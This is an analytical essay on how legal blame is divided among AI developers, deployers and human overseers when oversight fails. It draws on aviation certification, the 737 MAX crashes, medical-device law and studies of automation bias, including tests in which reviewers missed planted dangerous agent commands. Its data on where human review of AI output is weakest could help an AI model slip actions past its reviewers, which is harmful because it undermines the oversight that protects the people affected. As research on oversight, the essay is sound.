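# Dividing responsibility between AI developers and deployers when human oversight fails: lessons from aviation and medical devices

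## Who builds, who deploys, who checks, and how the law divides blame

Many organisations now use artificial intelligence on the condition that a person checks what it does. For example, a pharmacist reviews a drug order that a model has drafted, or a driver watches the road while software steers. This arrangement is usually called a human in the loop. The person must approve the system's output before it takes effect, or can step in while the system acts. Sometimes that person misses an error and somebody is hurt. Someone then has to bear the loss, and the parties most able to pay are usually the company that built the system and the organisation that deployed it. The law on AI is young, but people also supervise aircraft and medical devices that can kill, and regulators, courts and juries have dealt with the same problem in those fields for decades.

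Three roles recur in all of these fields. The developer builds the model or device, the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, and the overseer is the individual whose job is to check, approve or stop what the system does. In aviation these are the aircraft maker, the airline and the pilot; in medicine, the device maker, the hospital and the clinician. (Aviation law calls the deployer the "operator", and the European Union's AI legislation calls the developer the "provider".) The match is imperfect because pilots and clinicians do the work themselves with a machine's help, while the overseer of an AI system may spend all day only approving or rejecting work the machine has already done.

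Regulation sets duties before any harm occurs, for instance by requiring a licence, a test or minimum staffing. Liability comes afterwards, when a court decides whether the loss stays with the victim or moves to someone else. Botero Arcila's *AI Liability in Europe* treats liability as a kind of regulation after the event, and points out that a court needs a sufficient reason to shift a loss. A regulator's approval does not usually settle who pays. In the United States, federal agencies license aircraft and devices, while injury law is mostly state law, developed largely by judges. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains that Congress can displace state law by passing a statute.

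### Separate approvals for the machine and its user

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design and an airline's operations in separate proceedings. The maker applies for a type certificate, which covers the design of the aircraft and all its parts. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes this process in seven phases. The agency first fixes the "certification basis", the set of rules that the particular design must meet. The maker then plans how to show compliance with each rule, and the FAA inspects prototypes and oversees flight tests before it issues the certificate. A separate production certificate covers the factory's ability to build aircraft that match the approved design. The FAA's *Introduction to Certification* sets out five phases for an airline, in which the agency examines how the company runs its operations and manages hazards, and watches it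 operate an aircraft in "proving tests". The airline also has its own legal duty to provide service "with the highest possible degree of safety in the public interest".

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scrutinizes riskier medical devices more closely. The maker of a high-risk device must demonstrate its safety and effectiveness independently, through premarket approval. The maker of a low- to moderate-risk device can often take a shorter route, described in the FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)*, by showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on the market. The two devices must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. If the device meets this standard, the FDA "clears" it, usually within 90 days and typically without first inspecting the factory. The FDA's *Medical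 Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* stresses that this review also relies on safety and performance data. A firm that only sells components to other manufacturers does not have to file a 510(k), which is relevant when the component is an AI model.

Separate rules cover the hospital. To join Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly serves older Americans, a hospital must meet federal health and safety conditions. A state agency can inspect it for compliance. *Accrediting Organizations (AOs)*, from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explains that a hospital can instead earn "deemed status" through accreditation by a body such as the Joint Commission. Accreditation is voluntary because a hospital can choose a state survey instead (Federal Register, 2025). One condition directly affects human oversight because it requires the pharmacy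 to have "an adequate number of personnel" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020), but that clause doesn't specify how many orders one pharmacist may check.

The overseer has duties too. The US federal regulation *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (eCFR) makes the pilot "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and gives the pilot final authority over it. The airline rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) make the company responsible for operational control and the pilot responsible, in flight, for the safety of everyone on board, so their responsibilities overlap. In a hospital, the closest equivalent to the pilot's final authority is the pharmacist's verification of a drug order. According to *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System*, the pharmacist checks the dose, route and duration against the patient's kidney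 function, age, weight, allergies and other medicines before anyone dispenses the drug. US surveyors expect this review for nearly every order, with exceptions for emergencies.

### Fault, defects and causes

A tort is an act or omission that causes a harm for which the law gives a remedy. The most familiar tort is negligence, for which the injured person must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury the law recognises. A driver who hits a pedestrian while looking at a phone is the textbook example. Professionals face a stricter duty, so a doctor must meet the standard of care that prevails among doctors. Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, an employer may also have to pay for torts that employees commit while doing its business. Blaming a staff pharmacist therefore does little to protect a hospital from a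 patient's claim.

Under product liability, by contrast, the victim need not prove that anyone was careless. The classic American statement of this rule dates from 1965 and appears in the Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and professors. The text, reprinted in CALI's open casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, makes a commercial seller liable for the physical harm that a dangerously defective product causes, even if the seller "has exercised all possible care". A Restatement isn't binding until courts adopt it, but the vast majority of states adopted this part. According to the Congressional Research Service, one reason courts give for such a strict rule is that a business can often bear or insure against the loss more easily than the injured person can.

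Much then depends on what counts as a defect. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, which replaced the 1965 rule in the Institute's own scheme, distinguishes three kinds:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as one infusion pump that leaves the factory with a cracked seal.
- A design defect is a flaw in the plan itself, so every copy has it. The victim must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.
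- A warning defect is a lack of reasonable instructions or warnings that would have reduced such a risk.

Liability is fully strict only for manufacturing defects. For design and warnings, the Restatement applies a lower "reasonably safe" standard, according to a review on the legal-scholarship site Jotwell. An argument about whether a design was reasonable can look much like an argument about negligence. The requirement of an alternative design has been controversial partly because it puts a heavy burden of proof on the injured person.

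*Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma*, decided by the Supreme Court of Texas in 2007, shows why it matters whether a defect is classed as one of manufacturing or design. Tiburicio Ledesma's new pickup truck, with about 4,100 miles on it, hit two parked cars, and its rear axle assembly came apart. Ledesma said that the assembly failed first and made him lose control. Ford said that the crash broke it. The jury found for Ledesma by eleven to one and awarded $215,380. The court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not asked the jury whether the truck deviated from Ford's own specifications. Without that question, the jurors might have held Ford liable for the truck's design, and in Texas a design claim requires proof of a safer alternative. The court also held that a product's failure is generally not enough by itself to prove a defect.

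That holding is a problem for anyone injured by an AI system. A wrong answer is a failure in the ordinary sense, but no specification lists the right answer to every question, so it is hard to say what the output departed from. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, concedes that the distinction between manufacturing and design defects does not fit AI neatly, and proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Herbosch argues for targeted refinements to existing tort law, disagreeing with the many scholars who think AI is too opaque and unpredictable for it. One reason is that courts already handle uncertain causation in medical malpractice, where nobody can be sure how a patient would have fared under better treatment.

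Causation has two parts, factual cause and proximate cause. Under the "but-for" test, a defendant's breach or a product's defect is a factual cause if the injury would not have happened without it. A single accident can have many factual causes. Proximate cause narrows them to those direct enough, as a matter of public policy, to justify making someone pay, which typically limits defendants' liability to harms they could reasonably have anticipated. The driver with the phone is a proximate cause of the pedestrian's broken leg, but probably not of a burglary at the pedestrian's empty house a week later. When a developer relies on an overseer to catch mistakes, its liability depends heavily on whether it could reasonably have anticipated the overseer's lapse.

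### An invented case: the hospital pharmacy

In this hypothetical case, a hospital licenses a general-purpose AI model from its developer and uses it to build an agent, a program that reads patients' records and proposes medication orders. No order takes effect until a pharmacist approves it. One pharmacist approves 600 proposals in a ten-hour shift, which is one a minute without a break. One proposal in 200 is wrong, so an average shift includes three bad orders. One day the pharmacist approves an overdose that gravely injures the patient, and the loss is $10 million.

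Real hospitals are close to this scenario. OpenAI offers healthcare organisations access to its models and a toolkit for building agents, and suggests embedding them in clinical applications for tasks such as chart summarisation and care coordination. In Singapore, the National University Health System, NUHS (2026), plans to introduce a set of pharmacy tools from the end of 2027. One of them, MedVerify, reviews medication orders rather than writing them as the invented agent does, and flags doubtful ones for a pharmacist. It reached about 95 per cent accuracy in early testing. The scenario's pace of one order a minute is also realistic. NUHS pharmacists review almost 6,600 orders a day and spend about 310 hours a week on verification, which is about 24 seconds an order if both figures cover the same work.

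Some evidence suggests that pharmacists make more errors when they verify more orders. Pharmacy Times' *What Makes Pharmacist Mistakes More Likely* describes a study at a large medical centre in Houston that found 2.58 pharmacist errors per 100 shifts when the pharmacist verified 100 to 200 orders, 8.44 at 201 to 400, and 11.11 above 400. The invented pharmacist's 600 orders would fall in the top band. The study's abstract, *Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations*, gives a total of only 92 errors in 1,887,751 orders, all from voluntary reports, which tend to undercount. The rates per shift also look too high to fit so small a total. For both reasons, the direction of the trend is more reliable than its size.

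In the invented hospital, each party can blame another. Approving an overdose looks like a breach of the pharmacist's professional duty, and the hospital, as employer, would probably have to pay for it. The patient's lawyers can also accuse the hospital itself of negligence, since it built the agent, set the pace and relied on one person to find three errors in 600. Even a pharmacist who caught nine bad orders in ten would miss one every three or four shifts. The hospital will reply that the model produced the wrong dose, and that the developer sold the model knowing that hospitals would build on it. The developer will reply that it supplied a component, that the hospital designed the agent, and that a trained professional who could have refused the order approved it. The but-for test does not single out one party, because the patient would have been unharmed if either the wrong proposal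 or the approval had not happened, and a slower pace might also have prevented the harm.

American scholarship cited by Botero Arcila found that judges in such disputes usually hold the human in the loop liable, not the companies behind the automated system. Botero Arcila objects that this defeats the purpose of liability when the human has little power to prevent the error, because the incentive to take care then falls on someone who cannot act on it. The strength of this objection depends on how well people can check machines. Marshall (2026) reports in *Pharmacists must not be trapped by the promise of AI efficiencies* that in September 2026 a national commission on AI in healthcare told the British government that health professionals still need clarity on their responsibilities when they use AI.

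Who should pay the $10 million: the pharmacist who approved the order, the hospital that built the agent and set the pace, or the developer whose model produced the dose?

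## Why people who check machines miss errors

The pharmacist in the invented hospital could have approved the overdose for several reasons, and the reason affects who could have prevented it. The general problem is called over-reliance, which means trusting a system's output more than its reliability warrants. A high approval rate doesn't prove over-reliance, because a pharmacist who approves 597 of 600 orders may have correctly stopped the only three bad ones.

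The concept of over-reliance comes from research on pilots and other people who supervise machines. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called it "misuse" of automation, as Obidzinski and Oytana (2022) note in *Advisory algorithms and liability rules*. The opposite mistake, "disuse", often follows too many false alarms, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026). In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed over-reliance to how people divide limited attention and found that people skip independent checks most often when mentally overloaded.

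A pharmacist who notices that a dose looks high but defers to the model shows automation bias, which means following wrong advice. One who has stopped opening patients' kidney results because the last thousand orders were fine shows complacency. After years of relying on the model, a pharmacist may also lose the skill to work out the dose unaided. And a pharmacist who needs three minutes for a proper check but has only one will approve some orders without reviewing them, however alert and skilled they are. Only the hospital can fix this last problem, because it sets the pace of work.

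### How checking breaks down

Rare errors are hard to catch because people's attention fades when they have little to do. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives the example of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in 2021 after the autothrottle malfunctioned and the pilots failed to monitor the engine instruments for several minutes. In the invented pharmacy, a bad order turns up about once every three hours and twenty minutes. A more accurate model would make bad orders even rarer but would probably leave the pharmacist less ready for them.

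Heavy workloads also weaken human review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports from users of AI agents and judged that human review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what the command would do. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

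A language model's fluency may make over-reliance worse. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* argues that fluent explanations make a model's advice more credible, and NEJM Clinician, a publication for doctors, writes of a "fluency trap". But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this a plausible concern that none of the studies it found had tested directly.

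An overseer also needs something to check the output against. People defer more to an output when it is harder to corroborate, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A pharmacist can compare a dose with the patient's record, but a doctor can't verify a tumour that only the software can detect. The pharmacist has a similar problem if the hospital's agent supplies both the order and the summary of the record used to check it.

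Loss of skill develops more slowly, so an experiment that lasts an afternoon cannot detect it. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* describes this loss as a long-term risk that arises as doctors get fewer chances to practise. Medical Economics reports that researchers have already documented it among endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies.

### Doctors and pharmacists who received wrong advice

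In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

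The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the difference may reflect good advice that the first group never received. Another experiment, with 223 health professionals, did compare work with and without AI. Wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below the professionals' baseline, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI system's answers with their sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones.

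When the AI was wrong and the doctor had started out right, doctors who saw no support for the AI in the cited sources kept their own answer 92% of the time, compared with 34.8% for doctors who thought a source supported it. Although these percentages rest on 25 and 23 decisions, the gap is too wide to be due to chance. But the doctors judged the sources themselves, so those already inclined to accept the AI's answer may have read the sources more generously.

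Published rates of automation bias can be hard to compare. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathology experts abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. By the same method, the 23 right answers lost in the dermatology study are 3% of all 736 decisions. But these totals include every case where the AI was right, and an overseer's job is to catch the cases where it is wrong. In those cases, dermatology doctors who had started with the correct answer gave it up 17 times out of 48, or about 35%.

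Some people who repeat a machine's mistake would have made it anyway. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, ran 260 simulated consultations with 13 family doctors in Spain. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% if they could not, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 38.8% rate would matter in court, because a patient suing the AI's developer may fail the but-for test if the doctor would have erred anyway.

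Experience gives only partial protection against missing a machine's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Wrong advice may also mislead people when they think it comes from a human. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that, in an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, wrong advice reduced accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from a human or an AI.

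*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the invented hospital. Thirty US pharmacists looked at photographs of filled prescriptions and decided whether each showed the right drug. Working alone, they rejected 81.2% of the wrong drugs. When an AI approved a wrong drug without indicating its confidence, they rejected the drug 76.7% of the time. At that rate, the invented pharmacist would miss about seven bad orders in ten shifts. A real pharmacist might well do worse, because nearly a quarter of the prescriptions in the experiment were wrong, compared with one in 200 at the invented hospital.

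### How often programmers approve what an agent asks

Programmers who use coding agents have a task similar to the pharmacist's. The agent often asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't show whether users check the requests carefully, since most are probably harmless.

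The company therefore ran a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, replacing one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The hypothetical pharmacist gives more than 50 approvals within the first hour.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making an automated checker the default, and that checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no project of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But users can scrutinize an agent's work, and they reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Plans are probably easier to judge than lines of code, and they come up less often.

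In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were not significantly more careful about its actions. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents, which could have explained it if heavy users hear of more incidents. The survey relied on self-reports from volunteers and can't show that knowing about incidents makes people careless, but it suggests that telling overseers about the danger is a weak safeguard.

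People who approve actions without reviewing them can still be supervising. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an analysis of millions of interactions in which experienced users more often let the agent proceed without asking, but also interrupted it more often. Someone watching a program take shape over an hour can supervise this way, but the pharmacist gets a series of unrelated orders, each of which can hurt someone as soon as it takes effect.

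### What reduces over-reliance

The best-known remedy is to make people think before they accept the machine's answer, for instance by asking for their own judgment first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such "cognitive forcing" designs on 199 people. The designs reduced over-reliance compared with simple explanations, mostly among people who like effortful thinking. However, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that they also reduced reliance on correct advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias. Users also tend to find the most effective versions frustrating and cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

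Results also conflict on when people should see the AI's advice. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust*, describe one experiment in which doctors were more accurate when they saw the advice after making their own diagnosis. In another, veterinary radiologists did better when they saw it first, because those who had already made a diagnosis rarely changed their minds. If the pharmacist in the invented hospital had to work out each dose before seeing the agent's proposal, the hospital would lose much of its reason for buying the agent.

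Displaying the system's uncertainty is less disruptive. In the experiment by Lester and colleagues, pharmacists who saw the AI's confidence rejected the wrong drug in 25 of the 30 cases where the AI had approved it, compared with 23 of 30 for those who saw only its verdict. Each pharmacist had only two such cases, but the results for false alarms are based on many more decisions. Pharmacists working alone accepted 94.6% of correctly filled prescriptions. When the AI wrongly flagged one for rejection, they accepted it 81.2% of the time without the confidence display and 86.2% with it.

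*AI Watchdog* reports on five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. This suggests that an agent that shows the patient's latest kidney result beside the proposed dose would help the pharmacist more than one that adds a paragraph of reasoning.

The evidence for giving reviewers less to check is indirect. Anthropic's testers performed worse as requests piled up, and the Houston pharmacists reported more errors on busier shifts. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, however, time pressure did not change how often experts gave in to wrong advice, but it did make the resulting mistakes larger.

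A hospital could also measure its own miss rate by planting known errors among real orders, as Anthropic did with the planted command, with a safeguard to stop the errors before they reach a patient. Anthropic's test did not address whether people become more watchful when they expect planted errors, because the testers were not told what it was measuring. Htin would go further and require deployers to train operators on simulated failures.

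Any of these measures can go too far, because people also reject good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to a language model did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, even though the model scored well by itself. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors who had started out wrong ignored correct advice in about 36% of cases. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, which found no detectable sign in doctors' notes that they had adopted the chatbot's content directly. The trial didn't test how doctors respond to planted errors, but it is a reason not to assume that laboratory rates apply in ordinary practice.

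### When a lapse becomes foreseeable

A company that has measured how often people miss errors will struggle to argue that the next miss was unforeseeable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* states that constant requests lead to "approval fatigue". Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, published by the coding-tool company Cursor, write that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people do not always review AI output effectively and consistently. A patient's lawyer could use such statements against a developer or hospital that relied on human approval. Htin argues that an unforeseeable risk becomes a known one once it appears often enough in a database of AI failures.

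Foreseeability alone does not establish negligence. Under a test named after the American judge Learned Hand, a party is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If one missed error in 10,000 causes a $10 million injury, the expected loss from each missed error is $1,000. If a slower pace would let the pharmacist catch one more bad order per shift, the hospital would be negligent not to adopt it at a cost below $1,000 a shift. This calculation requires a measured miss rate.

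People can be blamed for a lapse even when it is predictable, as drivers who look at their phones are. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to classify her correctly. The safety driver had been streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. Htin sees the driver as a "liability sponge" who absorbed blame for a badly designed system, since passive monitoring leads people to seek stimulation. That criticism of how blame was divided is fair, but choosing to watch a show is different from losing concentration while trying to pay attention.

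There is also an economic reason to keep some responsibility on the user. Obidzinski and Oytana model a user who overestimates an algorithm's accuracy. The user stops making the effort to judge each case if only the manufacturer pays for harm, but making only the user pay lets the manufacturer exploit this misplaced trust and invest too little in quality.

How often overseers miss an error is evidence about whether an individual overseer was at fault, as well as the companies, because the law judges professionals against their peers. Suppose a pharmacist checking one order a minute misses an overdose. If most pharmacists would miss it at that pace, it is hard to call this one careless, and it is more natural to blame the pace. If nearly all of them would catch it, the pharmacist looks careless, and the hospital can more plausibly say it had good reason to rely on the check.

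## What the designer may assume about the human: aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

Some failures on an airliner are survivable only if a pilot reacts to them. The maker's case that the aircraft is safe therefore includes assumptions, made years before it carries passengers, about how quickly and how well pilots will respond. The FAA reviews that case before it approves the design. A developer that sells an AI system on the understanding that a person will check its output makes the same kind of assumption.

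### From an assumed response to a reliability target

The maker sets out its reasoning in a system safety assessment. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) defines this as a structured process for identifying the risks in an aircraft's systems and showing that the systems meet safety requirements. Engineers first list the ways each function can fail. They then work out how each failure would affect the aircraft and the people on board, and rate it as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic.

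The rating determines how rare the failure must be. By the usual convention, a major failure should happen at most about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once in 10 million, and a catastrophic one once in a billion. Designers must also make sure no single failure can cause a catastrophe, which often means adding a second sensor or computer.

Assumptions about pilots affect the severity rating. Suppose a fault makes the tail push the aircraft's nose down. If the pilot corrects it within seconds, the crew has some extra work and the failure is rated major. If the pilot doesn't, the aircraft may hit the ground and the failure is rated catastrophic. By the figures above, a maker that counts on the pilot is allowed to build a system 10,000 times more prone to this fault than one that doesn't. An optimistic assumption about pilots therefore permits less reliable hardware and software,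 so pilots will face the fault more often.

Aircraft makers have to assume something about pilots, because nobody can build an airliner that is safe whatever its pilots do. FAA guidance has long let makers assume that pilots will respond appropriately to a failure. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines or manufacturers, examined this practice after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), makers may rely on this assumption partly on the condition that they show their systems, controls and warnings minimise crew errors. The condition comes from section 25.1309 of the federal airworthiness rules, which governs safety assessments.

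An assumption about pilots is much harder to test than a sensor. The NTSB cites a 2002 study by the FAA and industry that found no method for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design. Two decades later, a working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) reviewed the official reports on the MAX. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023) noted that regulators still offered no guidance on how to validate the assumptions about pilots in a hazard assessment.

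### Designing for the errors of competent pilots

In 2013 the FAA adopted section 25.1302, a cockpit design rule that European regulators had had in place since 2006. The FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) explains that even trained, qualified and alert pilots make errors, and that the design of their equipment influences some of those errors. Under the rule, the manufacturer must show that qualified pilots trained on the equipment can safely perform all the tasks that go with its intended functions, both for each system by itself and for the systems in combination.

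Four more specific duties follow. The cockpit must give pilots the controls and information they need for those tasks. Both must be clear, within reach and suited to the urgency of the task, and pilots must be able to see the effects of their actions where safety depends on it. The equipment must behave predictably and let pilots intervene. Finally, it must help them manage, "to the extent practicable", the errors a maker can reasonably expect in service.

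This last duty does not cover malicious or reckless acts, acts under duress, or skill errors in manual flying. It does cover some deliberate choices, and the FAA gave the example of pilots who ignore a genuine alert because they think it is false. The aircraft maker Cessna objected that this would require manufacturers to manage pilots' deliberate acts. The FAA kept the example, reasoning that poor design can cause frequent false alarms, which lead pilots to dismiss real ones. By the same logic, a pharmacist who clicks past a genuine warning after many false ones has made an error that the designer should have anticipated.

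The FAA also said that a design does not have to compensate for deficiencies in pilots' training or experience. The maker is therefore responsible for a cockpit that competent pilots would misread, while pilot training falls under separate rules. The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, wanted the FAA to promote designs that keep pilots actively in control, because people who only monitor a system are slower to notice that it has failed. The FAA declined to require active involvement with every system, since that could overload the crew. But it agreed that a design should let pilots understand the situation, detect failures and see in time that they need to step in.

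Section 25.1302 works together with sections 25.1309 and 25.1322. Under section 25.1309, the maker analyses what happens when systems fail. Under section 25.1322, alerts must help pilots identify the problem and the right action, and pilots must be able to understand them in all foreseeable conditions, including when several appear at once. If a maker assumes in its 25.1309 assessment that pilots will respond correctly, it needs the kind of evidence required under sections 25.1302 and 25.1322 that competent pilots can tell what has gone wrong and what to do about it.

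A new version of an old aircraft does not automatically have to meet every later rule. The FAA lists several exceptions, for example when the change is not significant or when compliance would cost more than the safety benefit justifies. The 737 MAX was a new version of an older 737, and the NTSB relied on sections 25.1309 and 25.1322 in its analysis, not 25.1302.

### How Boeing rated MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and Boeing found in testing and analysis that they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was already high. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail. MCAS acted only when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from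 either of two angle-of-attack sensors could trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not, and rated that failure as major. The NTSB lists four assumptions that Boeing used in its assessment:

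- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to relieve heavy forces on the controls, for instance by re-trimming.
- Trained pilots would follow the emergency steps that they had memorised.

The emergency steps were those for a "runaway stabiliser". The pilot holds the control column firmly, disengages the autopilot, flips two cutout switches that disconnect the electric trim, and then trims the aircraft by hand.

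Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. One FAA guide to flight testing stated that "the pilot will take immediate action" to reduce such forces. The FAA approved the resulting assessment. Boeing could therefore argue that it had followed accepted practice, and that the regulator was partly responsible for any fault in that practice. The counter-argument is that a general assumption about pilots is not evidence of how they will respond to a particular failure in a particular cockpit.

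Boeing did try to get such evidence. In an engineering simulator, it moved the stabiliser at the rate and for the duration that MCAS would have moved it, and pilots assessed the result. They could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and feel the column getting heavier. In March 2016 Boeing decided to revise MCAS to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed. Pilots evaluated the hazards again in a simulator, and the hazard rating stayed the same.

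These tests reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not its cause. On the flights that later went wrong, the cause was a falsely high reading from an angle-of-attack sensor. That reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produced alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. Boeing simulated none of this, and the stabiliser assessment that the NTSB reviewed did not mention it. The simulator pilots had one clear problem to solve, while airline pilots would face it among several others. Some of the signs conflicted, since pilots ordinarily lower the nose in response to a stall warning but raise it to counter an unwanted MCAS input.

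### Three crews, three responses

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Its left angle-of-attack sensor was reading about 20 degrees higher than the right one. In the last six minutes or so, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots countered each push with the trim switches, though not fully for the last few, but did not cut off the electric trim that was causing the movement. They may have found a runaway stabiliser hard to recognise because the movement was not continuous. It stopped when they used the switches and began again a few seconds later.

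Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual. The new text described the effects of a false sensor reading and required pilots to turn off the electric trim with the cutout switches and leave it off. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. Its left sensor had failed in a similar way. After the second nose-down input, the crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data indicate that they used them. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder picked up two short electric trim inputs, which suggests that someone had switched the electric trim back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

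The Ethiopian crew thus carried out the main step Boeing was counting on and still lost the aircraft. A safety assessment that covers only whether the pilot responds leaves out how early the response has to come and how completely it has to undo the damage.

The third crew, who survived, flew the same Lion Air aircraft on the flight immediately before the crash, with the same false reading and the stick shaker running throughout. They countered several nose-down inputs before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain set the cutout switches, then set them back to normal, and the problem returned almost at once. He cut off the trim again, and the crew worked through three checklists and flew on using manual trim.

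This success proves that ordinary airline pilots could recover with all the distracting alerts present, which a court might consider if it had to decide whether the pilots of Flight 610 were careless. It does not show that Boeing's assumption was reasonable, because the severity rating depends on how many crews would recover, and one success cannot establish that nearly all of them would. If 95% of crews recovered from this failure, the chance of losing two or more aircraft in three such flights would be below 1%. That calculation treats the three flights as a random sample, but investigators studied them because two aircraft crashed, and a crew that recovered easily elsewhere might have left no trace. One in three is therefore also a poor estimate of the recovery rate.

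The successful crew is also weaker support for Boeing than it looks. Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise the failure and act immediately, but the NTSB found that the crews on all three flights, including this one, did not respond that way. This crew recovered after several rounds of correction and an experiment with the switches.

Their success did not prevent the next crew from meeting the same fault. According to the NTSB, the captain told an engineer after landing about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a pressure warning light, but the NTSB's summary of the conversation does not mention the repeated nose-down movement. A hospital can lose information in the same way if it records only the overdoses that reach patients, because the overdoses that pharmacists catch are also evidence of how often the model is wrong.

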